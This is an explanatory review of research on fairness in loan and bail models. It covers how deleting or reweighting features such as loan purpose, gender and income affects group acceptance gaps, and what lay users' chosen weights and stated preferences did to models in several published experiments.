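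These figures are weak evidence about the size of any gap. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference, which happens easily with 310 women. The coding of sex in these data is also faulty, and the researchers tested the tree on the same loans they had used to train it. They repeated the exercise on 25,983 credit card clients in Taiwan, holding out a third for testing. Giving everyone the same value for a previous payment removed the significant difference in an XGBoost model and reduced the AUC only from 0.770 to 0.767.

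In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) ran a much larger experiment on 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017. They trained four types of model to predict whether the lender would decline an application, using 13 features that did not include race. They then removed one feature at a time and retrained the models.

The fairness score compares prediction errors, not acceptance rates. An application's error is the distance between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The researchers rank all applications by error and plot how quickly each racial group's errors accumulate along the ranking. The score is 1 if the two groups' curves are identical, and lower if they diverge.

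Loan purpose, which records whether the loan is for buying, improving or refinancing a home, had the largest effect in all four models. Removing it raised the fairness score but made the predictions considerably less accurate. The table also shows a second measure from the same paper, a test statistic that corrects for differences in group size. A higher value means the groups' errors are less equal.

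| Model | Fairness score, with and without loan purpose | Test statistic, with and without | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 and 0.69 | 79 and 137 | −0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.67 and 0.75 | 19 and 41 | −0.054 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.66 and 0.67 | 73 and 94 | −0.051 |
| Neural network | 0.66 and 0.67 | 70 and 90 | −0.056 |

Removing loan purpose improved the fairness score in every model, but by the test statistic it made the errors less equal in every model. A simulation by Atif and Giudici gives good reason to trust the test statistic more. They added noise to the predictions for a minority of 10 per cent, which roughly doubled the minority's average error in the logistic model. The fairness score improved from 0.59 to 0.72, while the test statistic correctly rose from 0.2 to 14. The minority in the mortgage data is about the same size, at 9.4 per cent,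 so the benefit of removing loan purpose is doubtful, but the loss of accuracy is clear.

The measures also give conflicting results for the most obvious proxy for race, the minority population of the applicant's neighbourhood. Removing it lowered the fairness score in three of the four models but improved the test statistic in the same three. Applicant income was never among the five most influential features and, judging by the published figures, removing it changed the fairness score by less than 0.005 in every model. The data did not include employment length.

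Sharma tested a compromise between keeping a proxy and deleting it. A second model calculates a correction from a person's other features and adds it to the proxy's value. It is trained to reduce the protected group's share in the range of proxy values that most reveals group membership, with a penalty for large corrections. In the Californian census data, where low education was a clue to membership of "some other race", a model that predicted income had an AUC of 0.896 with education and 0.887 without it.

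One version of the correction reduced the group's largest share in any range from 29 to 16 per cent and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that deleting education would have lost. Adding enough random noise to reduce the share to just 26 per cent kept only about a tenth of that accuracy. The experiment didn't measure acceptance rates, so it doesn't show whether the correction narrowed any gap between groups. The correction also changes a person's recorded education according to features correlated with the person's group.

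### Who gains and who loses within each group

A change that helps a group on average can still harm some of its members. In the two-feature example without correlation, doubling the weight of employment length raises group 1's acceptance rate from 36 to 39 per cent. Out of every 1,000 members, 67 gain a loan and 34 lose one. Those who lose a loan have relatively high incomes but short employment. In group 0, 67 out of every 1,000 members lose a loan, while the 34 who gain one have long employment and lower incomes.

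Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to closing gaps in this way. They criticise training methods that use the protected attribute to make acceptance rates more equal but produce a model that doesn't take it as an input. Such a model can raise a group's acceptance rate only by favouring features that are common in the group. It therefore rewards people with those features, whether or not they belong to the group, and penalises members who lack them.

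Their example is an invented company that has always hired on work experience alone. Women average 5 years of experience and men 11, so the company has hired far more men. Women also have longer hair, which has nothing to do with the job. The researchers generated data on 2,000 such people and applied a published method for equalising hiring rates. The model then hired women at 1.05 times the rate of men, but only by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the company would have hired before, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before.

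They found a milder version in real applications. The data covered about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a US university, where men and women had almost equal admission rates. To simulate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the admitted women's outcomes to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The equalising method raised the DPR from 0.71 to 0.78 and turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of these were for women whose other features looked more typical of men, so the harm to women was rare among the more than 4,000 test cases.

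Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Lipton and colleagues prefer a separate cut-off for each group. They argue that once a lender has decided how many people to accept from each group, it makes the fewest mistakes by accepting those most likely to repay within each group. Any other choice replaces one of them with someone less likely to repay. Separate cut-offs produce this selection. A model that doesn't use group membership can't do better, and it does as well only if it makes the same decisions.

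Separate cut-offs also keep everyone in the same order within their group, and the lender can set them so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a loan. In the admissions data, they reached a DPR of almost 1 with less than 1 per cent lower accuracy than the equalising method, whose DPR never exceeded 0.78. On the Taiwanese credit card data, the equalising method moved the ratio of the two sexes' predicted default rates from 0.88 to 0.85, further from equality, and reduced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. The researchers attribute such failures to approximations in that particular method.

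The objection applies only partly to weights that users set by hand. Hair length was irrelevant to the job, whereas employment length may help predict repayment. If the old model gave employment length too little weight, raising it ranks applicants more accurately within each group and also narrows the gap. If the old weight was already right, raising it has the same effect as weighting hair length, and the 34 members of group 1 who lose their loans are better risks than some of the people who replace them. The acceptance rates are the same in both cases, so only repayment data can distinguish them.

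Later theoretical work mostly supports the objection. Generali Lince and colleagues showed that when a model can't see group membership, the most accurate score with the same distribution in every group infers each person's group. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that this score also generally changes the order of people within each group. When the model can see the group, the most accurate score with equal distributions keeps the original order.

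They also show that, under the equal-rates condition, the best blind rule for a strict lender sometimes accepts a person whom the best blind rule for a lenient lender rejects. This can't happen with an ordinary score, where anyone who fails a low cut-off also fails a higher one, and an applicant would find it very hard to understand.

Divol and Gaucher still consider blind models necessary in practice, because the law may forbid using the protected attribute or the lender may not have it when it makes the decision. This is the strongest defence of such methods. The harm within groups remains, but lenders cannot always use separate cut-offs instead.

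*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the criticism to what happens after a lender or employer starts using the model. It argues that these methods ignore why the groups differ, and that the incentives they create could amplify the injustice they are meant to reduce. Lipton and colleagues had already identified one such incentive for developers, who can make an equalising method work better by adding features that reveal the protected attribute, even if those features don't help predict who will repay.

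## Did lay users' weights make loan models fairer?

Real users change several weights at once, for different reasons, and often disagree. Three experiments have collected weights from lay users of a loan model and measured the effect on group fairness. In the first, which used a logistic model, the pooled weights raised the DPR for nationality from 0.718 to 0.814. In the second, which used XGBoost, the users' labels and weights together raised the DPR for gender, marital status and age by 0.01 or 0.02. In the third, which also used XGBoost, they lowered it from 0.85 to 0.78 for gender and from 0.68 to 0.53 for age.

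### Nationality in a logistic model

In the first experiment, Nakao and colleagues trained their model on 700 of the company's 1,000 past decisions and showed participants the other 300 applications. The model was not a good predictor. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on acceptances and on rejections, was 0.618, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The 388 participants had 20 minutes to consider whether the decisions were fair and to suggest improvements. They could see the weights, but not any fairness measure or the effects of their changes. More than half had programming experience or knew something about AI, machine learning or statistics, so not all were strictly lay users. The 230 people who changed weights did so for an average of 3.7 applications each.

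The researchers used these weights in two ways:

| Weights | DPR for nationality |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.718 |
| All users' suggestions, averaged separately for each application | 0.814 |
| One user's average weights, applied to all applications: the 115 users who raised the DPR | 0.91 on average |
| The same, for the 115 users who lowered it | 0.63 on average |

The pooled result is just above the commonly used threshold of 0.8. But each application had its own weights, so the result describes 300 adjusted decisions, not a model that could score a new applicant. Participants also gave feedback on the same 300 applications used to measure fairness, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other applicants.

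It may also depend on very few decisions. Nakao and colleagues don't say how many of the 300 applicants were foreigners. Suppose 30 were, and the model accepted 15 of them and 70 per cent of the citizens. Accepting two more foreigners would then raise the DPR from 0.71 to 0.81.

Rejecting about 22 more citizens would have the same effect, and there is some reason to suspect that this happened. Of the 2,637 decisions that participants marked as unfair, 58 per cent were acceptances of citizens and only 14 per cent were rejections of foreigners, so most of the complaints were that the model had been too generous. Participants objected to 24 per cent of the decisions they judged about foreigners, against 16 per cent for citizens, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found the problem with nationality. But about a third of the objections to decisions about foreigners were to acceptances.

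If the weights followed these complaints, some of the rise in DPR came from citizens losing loans. The published results don't show how much, because they omit both the acceptance rates behind the 0.814 and the accuracy of the adjusted decisions.

The individual results are less encouraging because they split evenly between improvement and harm, as one would expect if users had changed the weights without regard to nationality. The average gain (0.19) was about twice the average loss (0.09), but some of the gains went past equality. Nakao and colleagues always divide the foreigners' acceptance rate by the citizens', so their ratio can exceed 1. The 115 higher ratios had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If all of them had been between 0.718 and 1, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.13, so some users' weights must have made the model accept foreigners more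 often than citizens. A ratio of 1.5 would count as an improvement here, although it is as unequal as a ratio of 0.67.

### Why averaging can help

In a logistic model, averaging the users' weights is the same as averaging the sums they would have given the applicant:

(1/*m*) Σᵢ (Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + *c*) = Σⱼ *w̄*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + *c*

Here *m* is the number of users, *w*ᵢⱼ is user *i*'s weight for feature *j*, *x*ⱼ is the applicant's value, *w̄*ⱼ is the average weight and *c* is the constant.

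The income weight was 0.5 for the applicant who earns 2,400 euros a month. If one user raises it to 0.9, the sum is 0.56 and the model approves the loan. If another lowers it to 0.3, the sum is −0.88 and the model rejects the application. The average of the two users' weights is 0.6, which gives a sum of −0.16, halfway between their sums, and the model rejects the application.

Pooling users' changes cancels out opposite ones and keeps those that most users agree on. If users had changed the weights in random directions, pooling enough of their changes would have brought the DPR back to 0.718. The rise to 0.814 is therefore some evidence that users tended to change the weights in ways that helped foreigners relative to citizens.

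It isn't conclusive, because there were only about three suggestions per application, too few for random changes to cancel completely. The random changes that remain can raise the DPR by themselves, because they spread out the scores within each group without changing the average gap between groups. With equal groups, bell curves and half of all applicants accepted, as in the earlier examples, raising the DPR from 0.718 to 0.814 through noise alone would take noise with a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of the original scores. The actual noise was probably smaller, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise. A comparison with randomly moved bars would have settled this, but the researchers didn't make one.

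The individual models had much less protection from noise. A typical user's weights came from fewer than four applications and then decided all 300.

Nakao and colleagues also pooled the weights within 12 overlapping groups of participants. They formed the groups from national scores for six cultural traits, such as a society's tolerance of uncertainty, with a high and a low group for each trait. All 12 sets of pooled weights improved on the DPR of 0.718, with values from 0.792 to 0.888, which again suggests that pooling helps. Three groups stayed below 0.8. The differences between cultures are weak evidence because each person belonged to six groups, the scores describe countries rather than individuals, and 345 of the 388 participants came from Europe.

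### The weights that separated the two halves

Since the model disadvantaged foreigners, one might expect the users who improved the DPR to have changed the weight of nationality. They didn't do so noticeably more than the others (p = 0.27). The clearest differences were in other features:

| Feature | Average weight, users who raised the DPR | Average weight, users who lowered it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
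| Credit risk level | −0.81 | −1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Type of loan | −0.07 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| Has a joint mortgage | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Years of business with the bank | −0.21 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

If the researchers tested all 26 features, chance would probably produce one or two p-values below 0.05, so only credit risk level and type of loan stand out clearly.

Among the users who lowered the DPR, the weight on credit risk was −1.00 with almost no variation. This was presumably the original weight, since so many people are unlikely to have dragged a bar to exactly the same place. If so, the users who widened the gap had left credit risk alone, and at least some of those who narrowed it had made it count for less.

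One would expect this if the company's risk rating accounted for a larger share of the gap than of the variation in scores, but the researchers don't report how citizens and foreigners differed on it. Another possible explanation is that, if the ratings were positive numbers, weakening a negative weight raised everyone's score, which by itself tends to raise the DPR when the cut-off is fixed.

The comparison also can't show which feature caused the improvement, since users often changed several weights together. It does show that people can change the gap for nationality without treating nationality differently, and perhaps without intending to.

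### Two experiments with XGBoost

Taka and colleagues collected users' weights and labels in two studies with the Home Credit data. Users labelled decisions as fair or unfair. Both studies used XGBoost with 49 features, including gender, age and marital status.

In study 1, the model was built from a sample of 100,000 loans. Fifty-eight people without a background in AI had 20 minutes to examine its decisions on new applications. They could not see the effect of their feedback. All 58 gave labels, and 49 also gave weights. The researchers retrained the model afterwards.

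The 66 people in study 2 worked with a smaller model, trained on 10,000 loans, and examined 100 applications. The software retrained each person's own model after every piece of feedback and showed its new accuracy, DPR and AOD. Users could undo a change if they disliked the result.

The table shows the models that the researchers trained on everyone's feedback together:

| Model | Accuracy | DPR: gender | DPR: marital status | DPR: age | AOD: gender | AOD: marital status | AOD: age |
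|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1**, original | 66.6% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Fair and unfair labels | 66.1% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Unfair labels only | 65.0% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Labels and weights | 65.5% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| **Study 2**, original | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
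| Unfair labels only | 69.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Unfair labels and weights | 68.0% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

In study 1, the DPR rose for all three attributes whichever feedback the researchers used, while accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. These effects are small, especially since the researchers weighted the training data so that the feedback contributed as much as the existing loans.

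These results also vary between analyses. In an earlier analysis of the same 58 people's feedback, Taka and colleagues found that labels and weights together left the DPR for gender almost unchanged (up 0.06 per cent) and lowered it by 3.9 per cent for marital status and 5.8 per cent for age. In the later analysis, the DPR rose for all three, by 1.7, 2.0 and 1.0 per cent respectively. Because the direction of the effect for marital status and age depends on the analysis, it is safer to say that study 1 found no clear effect than that users made the model fairer.

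The changes in study 2 were larger and mostly for the worse. With labels and weights, the DPR for gender fell from above the 0.8 threshold to below it, and AOD rose for gender and age. But the test set had only 1,000 loans, and the researchers give no margins of error. If each of the two age groups in the ratio had 150 people, a DPR of 0.68 would have a margin of error of about 0.16. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, so the fall in the age DPR from 0.68 to 0.53 is probably real, but the change from 0.71 to 0.69 for marital status may well be due to chance.

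The two studies do not show that seeing fairness figures makes people do more harm. They also differed in their training data, their applications and the fairness of the original model, and participants were not randomly assigned between them.

### What the labels did

The applications in study 1 had no recorded outcome, so a fair label added the application to the training data with the model's own decision as the true outcome, and an unfair label added it with the opposite decision. Fair labels therefore taught the model to repeat its own decisions, which may explain why the DPR for marital status rose more when the researchers left those labels out.

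Leaving them out means that people who are content with a decision have no influence. Suppose 6 people call an acceptance unfair and 60 others who see it don't. The pooled training data will contain six copies of the application labelled as a rejection and no feedback in favour of accepting it. This probably mattered in practice, because all participants saw the applications in the same order and many commented on the same ones.

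In study 2, the 100 applications came with recorded outcomes, and Taka and colleagues write that they flipped the "target value" of the ones users called unfair, which could mean either the model's decision or the recorded outcome. If they flipped the decision, the feedback worked as in study 1. If they flipped the recorded outcome, the feedback had the opposite of its intended effect wherever the model had been wrong, which was about 30 per cent of the time. For example, if the model rejected somebody who had repaid, calling the rejection unfair would have changed the repayment to a default and trained the model to reject similar people. This is therefore only a possible reason for the worse results.

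### What the weights added

The table shows how DPR changed when the researchers added weights to a model that used only labels, which gives an estimate of what the weights contributed. For study 1, the labels-only model is the one that used both fair and unfair labels.

| Comparison | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, pooled | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Study 1, pooled, earlier analysis | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
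| Study 1, average of individual models | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Study 2, pooled | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Study 2, average of individual models | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the pooled model in study 2 changed much. Labels alone lowered its DPR for age by 0.05, and adding the weights lowered it by another 0.10. For marital status, the labels raised the DPR by 0.04, but the weights then lowered it by more than that. Adding the weights also reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and raised AOD for all three attributes.

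The comparison is imperfect in both studies. In study 1, the version with weights excluded the nine people who gave no weights, so the two versions also differ in their training data. The weights had no effect if column sampling was off.

In study 2, both pooled versions seem to have used the same flipped cases. If so, a difference as large as 0.10 suggests that the weights had an effect. But XGBoost takes only one list of feature weights per training run, and Taka and colleagues don't explain how they turned 66 people's changing weights into one list. The harm could come from the users' preferences or from how the researchers combined them.

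For the individual models in study 2, users chose each step after seeing how the model had responded to the last one, so removing the weights from the record afterwards doesn't show what they would have done with labels alone.

### Pooled and individual models

Averaged over all participants, the individual models came out as follows:

| Models | DPR: gender | DPR: marital status | DPR: age | AOD: gender | AOD: marital status | AOD: age |
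|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1**, original | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Fair and unfair labels | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Labels and weights | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| **Study 2**, original | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Unfair labels only | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Unfair labels and weights | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

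In study 2, the individual models were on average less unequal than the pooled one. With labels and weights, the DPR for age was 0.64 in the individual models and 0.53 in the pooled model. AOD for age improved to 0.32 in the individual models but worsened to 0.42 in the pooled model. In the logistic experiment, by contrast, pooling gave a better result than half of the users got alone.

Averaging users' weights in a logistic model produces a compromise between the users. But new trees grown on one training set of everyone's flipped cases can respond to a combination of cases that no single user supplied, so the resulting model need not lie between the individual models.

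In Study 2, each user also saw figures only for their own model, and could undo a change that lowered the DPR. The pooled model had the worst figures, but the researchers built it later, so no participant saw it or could correct it.

The averages for individual models need some care because, in study 1, Taka and colleagues scored each model by its average fairness over all the steps, not its final value. They did this because fairness fluctuated as each new case arrived. If a user starts at a DPR of 0.76 and raises it to 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and finally 0.86, the method records 0.82, which understates the improvement by 0.04. It understates harm in the same way. If study 2 used the same method, as seems likely, part of the difference between its individual and pooled models comes from this averaging.

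Averages over participants also hide how much the results varied between them. In study 1, when the researchers used only unfair labels, about a quarter of participants made the DPR for gender worse. Almost all of them improved the AOD for gender, but most worsened it for marital status and age. In study 2, with labels and weights, most people greatly improved the AOD for age, while a few worsened it by as much.

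In study 1, Taka and colleagues tested whether participants' age, gender or ethnicity was related to the DPR and AOD of their models, as it might be if people helped their own group. They found no effect, but with 58 participants, the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

### The weights people chose

Users mostly wanted the features that describe an applicant's finances to count for more. The table shows how many people changed each weight and by how much on average. A dash means the feature was not among the 12 most frequently changed in study 2.

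| Feature | People, study 1 | Average change | People, study 2 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | +313% | 39 | +7% |
| Owns property | 23 | +283% | 27 | +120% |
| Housing situation | 24 | +166% | – | – |
| Marital status | 22 | +134% | 23 | +47% |
| Income type | 27 | +113% | 28 | +100% |
| Years in current employment | 25 | +105% | 33 | +3% |
| Age | 23 | +63% | 44 | −2% |
| Highest education level | 24 | −52% | – | – |
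| Owns car | 39 | −63% | 28 | +5% |
| Gender | 28 | −73% | 26 | infinite |

The percentages exaggerate the increases because a weight can fall by at most 100 per cent but can rise without limit. If one user halves a weight and another doubles it, their changes are −50 and +100 per cent, which average to +25 per cent even though the users made opposite changes. Small starting weights make this worse. Moving a weight from 0.01 to 0.05 is a 400 per cent rise, while moving one from 0.40 to 0.50 is a 25 per cent rise, even though it is a bigger step on the slider. The infinite change for gender in study 2 means that at least one person raised its weight from zero.

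For the same reason, the small average change in the weight on age in study 2 is hard to interpret. Taka and colleagues write that 44 participants wanted age to matter less, but an average of −2 per cent could equally come from a mixture of increases and decreases. If all 44 did lower the weight, they lowered it very little on average.

In study 1, users cut the weight of gender by 73 per cent, which was the clearest attempt to reduce the role of a protected attribute. The pooled results show little effect from this cut. The DPR for gender rose by 1.71 per cent both with and without the users' weights, although the AOD improved somewhat more with them. Users in that study also raised the weights of age and marital status, so they were not trying to remove protected attributes in general.

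These data don't establish whether the large weight increases for income and property caused the changes in DPR. Users changed many weights together, the researchers then rescaled them all, and `feature_weights` doesn't set how many points a feature adds to the score.

### Did anyone delete a protected attribute?

Taka and colleagues mention that two participants in study 2 removed protected attributes, one of them age and the other marital status. Here, "removed" means that the participants took the attributes off the panel that displayed fairness figures. The model kept using both attributes as inputs.

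A further measure confirms that the pooled models still used the protected attributes. The researchers changed a person's recorded gender, age or marital status and checked whether the decision changed. A score of 1 means the decision never changed.

| Model in study 2 | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Pooled, unfair labels only | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
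| Pooled, unfair labels and weights | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

If the score is the share of decisions that stay the same when the recorded gender is changed, that change would have reversed about 12 per cent of decisions both before and after the feedback. Deleting gender from the inputs would have made the score exactly 1. The pooled weights would not have helped a user who cared only about the direct use of gender, even though the gap in acceptance rates changed considerably.

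### Choosing the inputs

A newer experiment comes closer to testing deletion, because its participants decided which features went into the model. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, gave non-experts ten minutes to build the best-performing model they could from 10,000 US mortgage records. Participants ticked the features they wanted from a list that included race, gender and ethnicity, and picked one of three algorithms. Half saw only the model's accuracy and a related performance score. The other half also got a warning when they ticked a sensitive feature, and a chart of each group's true positive rate after training.

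After exclusions, 17 people remained in each half. Those with the warning and chart used 1.12 of the three sensitive features on average, compared with 2.35 in the other half. Their models also had smaller gaps in true positive rates. Each model's largest gap for any of the three attributes (its worst-case EOD) averaged 0.047 with the warning and chart and 0.142 without them (p = 0.003).

Deletion may have contributed to this difference, but participants could have produced it in other ways. The chart showed them the gaps, so they could try several models and keep the one with the smallest. They could also change the algorithm and the other features. The gap can also shrink because a model becomes less selective. For example, a model that approves everybody has a true positive rate of 1 in every group and therefore an EOD of zero. Li and Toxtli-Hernández don't report the final models' accuracy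 or acceptance rates, which would help to rule this out. The recorded outcome was also the lender's own past decision, which makes a small EOD weaker evidence of fairness.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of deleting a protected attribute or of changing the weight of one proxy, such as income. The logistic experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a weight, because its scores followed directly from the weights users set, but users changed several at once. Isolating an effect would require starting from the same model, making one change at a time, and accepting the same number of applicants before and after. Users' preferences could still determine which changes to test.

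Part of this could be done with existing material. Taka and colleagues published their participants' feedback and the code for both studies, so another team could delete gender from one of the models, retrain it and compare the result with the users' version. The loan data behind the logistic experiment came from a private company, which makes that result harder to check. No outside team appears to have published a replication of any of the three weighting experiments or a new analysis of the open feedback data. The evidence on user-set weights therefore comes mostly from one group of connected researchers, and Nakao and Stumpf co-authored the papers on all three experiments.

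## Which features do people want removed or reweighted, and why?

When researchers ask lay users about the inputs of a loan model, the users most often complain that a feature has nothing to do with repaying a loan. They say this about protected attributes such as sex and age, but also about whether the applicant has a telephone.

### Looking beyond protected attributes

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, held individual sessions of nearly two hours with 30 people who had no training in AI. The participants explored a logistic model built on the German credit data. They picked and ranked the features that mattered for judging its fairness, and chose a fairness measure and a tolerance for each. The main analysis covers 26 participants, because the other four instead judged fairness by asking who can afford the loan.

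People who picked a feature were asking for a check on the model's outcomes, not for the feature's removal. Someone who picked housing, for example, wanted to know whether the model treated renters and owners fairly.

Participants picked six features on average. The most common choices were gender and foreign-worker status (21 people each), followed by age (20), telephone (15), number of dependants (12) and loan purpose (10). According to Luo and colleagues, experts who use these data often check only gender, age and foreign-worker status. Together, the participants picked 19 of the 20 features, all but the loan amount.

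Sixteen people said the protected or sensitive features were irrelevant to repayment, and 12 objected to judging people by inherent traits or social labels. Nine said some of the other features carried no useful information, and one of them called the telephone field "nonsense". Eight objected to prejudging people's choices, such as what they want the loan for.

A feature that seems irrelevant may still predict repayment. Hurlin and colleagues trained a decision tree on the same data. Deleting loan purpose reduced its accuracy much more than deleting the telephone field, which had almost no effect.

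Only three of the 26 participants explicitly wanted features left out of training. They named telephone, gender, foreign-worker status and length of residence, which they considered irrelevant. But the measures that participants chose suggest wider support for removal. The most popular was counterfactual fairness, which in this study meant changing one feature on an application and checking that the decision stays the same. It accounted for 31 of the 128 feature-measure pairs that participants chose. Deleting a feature guarantees a perfect result on this test, even if proxies for that feature still affect the decision.

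No participant chose demographic parity, the equality of acceptance rates that DPR measures. Participants also tolerated little deviation from a perfect result. Those who chose counterfactual fairness would accept an average deviation of 6 per cent for age and 4.75 per cent for the telephone feature.

The sample was small and unusually well educated, as 29 of the 30 people had a university degree. The software also showed an explanation of what protected features are, which may have prompted some people to pick gender and age.

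### Rules for inputs and weights

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training wrote their own fairness criteria for a logistic model of the German credit data, with help from software and a researcher. Of their 47 criteria, 18 were procedural, meaning they set rules for how the model may use its features. The paper reports that 10 people wrote procedural criteria in one place and 12 in another.

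Ten of the procedural criteria banned features from training. One participant banned gender, foreign-worker status and telephone. Another wanted to replace gender, telephone and loan purpose with savings and salary, because savings and salary show whether someone can repay. A third asked why a lender would collect gender or foreign-worker status at all if it was going to exclude them.

The other eight set rules for the weights. One participant required the model to use credit history and savings, give gender and age a weight of zero, and give credit history more weight than any other feature. Another wanted credit history to count for less than savings or the current account, so no set of weights satisfies both people. Such rules depend on the units of each feature, because the study measured importance by the model's weights.

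Several people said that a feature could stay in the model if it contributed nothing. This can produce a different model from banning the feature. If a developer removes gender and retrains, the other weights can shift to reproduce part of its influence. Those weights stay the same if the developer trains with gender and then sets its weight to zero. In a linear model, setting the weight to zero ranks applicants exactly as Pope and Sydnor's averaging method does. The participants probably didn't have this difference in mind, but a developer who carries out their wishes has to choose between the two methods.

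Eight of the 18 wrote criteria for both procedures and outcomes. One outcome criterion required that changing an applicant's gender never change the decision and that men and women have equal acceptance rates. Deleting gender guarantees the first condition but not the second.

### Whether the preference for blind models survives bad consequences

People may want gender deleted because they think using it is wrong in itself, or because they expect deletion to help women. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) tried to separate these motives with an experiment on US bail decisions. They concluded that many people who prefer blind models do not hold that preference as an absolute principle.

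Nyarko and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people chosen to represent the US population about models that estimate how dangerous it would be to release a defendant before trial. Among people who received no further information, 90 per cent preferred a model that ignores race and 65 per cent preferred one that ignores gender.

Others first read a short expert argument that a blind model could lead to worse outcomes for Black or female defendants. In the version about race, the argument was that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three earlier arrests are weaker evidence of danger for a Black man than for a white man, and a model that can't see race overestimates the Black man's risk. On average, these readers had no clear preference for or against blindness. Opinions shifted by a similar amount among 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

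A third group of participants saw invented release rates. The blind model always released half of the defendants in each group, while the model that used race or gender released between 30 and 70 per cent of Black or female defendants. The more of these defendants it released, the more people supported using race or gender.

Consequences therefore matter to many people, but the experiment probably overstates how firmly they changed their minds. The written argument was one-sided, and it increased support for using race more than any of the release rates did. When respondents had to choose between principle and outcomes as the reason for a blind model, most still chose principle. Only 25 per cent of those who received no further information, and 32 per cent of those who did, chose outcomes.

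Accuracy can change people's minds too. Nyarko and colleagues cite a survey of 100 online workers in which 21 per cent considered it fair to use race in such a model, rising to 42 per cent if race made the predictions more accurate. For gender, the share rose from 26 to 55 per cent.

If these attitudes carry over to loans, they don't support a single policy for all protected attributes. On the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, deletion helped Black borrowers but hurt women, so someone who wants to help both groups might delete race and keep gender.

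### The affordability view

The four people Luo and colleagues left out of their main analysis believed that a loan decision should depend on the applicant's ability to repay, a view the paper calls affordability fairness. They wanted the model to use features such as the loan amount, existing credits and the current account, and they disregarded gender. Two added that everyone should go through the same evaluation. One said that a bank's main objective is not to act "on the basis of morality only".

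People who hold this view would tend to give more weight to income and employment. Income limits the instalments a borrower can pay, and a stable job makes it more likely that the income will continue. These participants couldn't choose income because the German data don't include it, but many users in the experiments by Taka and colleagues gave it more weight.

A supporter of affordability would judge a higher weight on income or employment by whether it helps identify the people who can repay, so they have no reason to object if it also widens a group gap. For the same reason, this view doesn't justify raising those weights beyond the values that best predict repayment.

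This view also doesn't always support deleting protected attributes. People who call gender irrelevant to repayment are making a factual claim that can be wrong. In the study by Coots and colleagues, the model that left out gender slightly overestimated women's risk of default, so a lender that cared only about repayment would put gender back. Similarly, the participant who wanted decisions based on savings and salary accepted that a bank might use age because some age groups carry more risk.

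### Features that carry past disadvantage

The opposing view is that income and employment length partly reflect how other people have treated the applicant. If employers have passed over foreigners, foreigners tend to have lower pay and shorter employment, and a lender that gives these features a high weight makes it harder for them to get credit too. A rejection can also prolong the disadvantage, for example if the applicant needed a car loan to take a better job. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, warn more generally that algorithms used to distribute loans and other resources could entrench disparities by race, ethnicity and gender.

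In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people in the United States to rate how fair it was to use each of ten COMPAS inputs in bail decisions. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts the risk posed by criminal defendants. The table gives some of the results for the 196 online workers in the sample. The remaining answers were neutral.

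| Input | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Stability of employment and living situation | 62% | 29% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Employment and living situation are the features most like those in a loan model, and most people accepted their use even in bail decisions. The survey's sample question was how often the defendant had trouble paying bills. Support would probably be higher for loans, where trouble paying bills is more obviously relevant.

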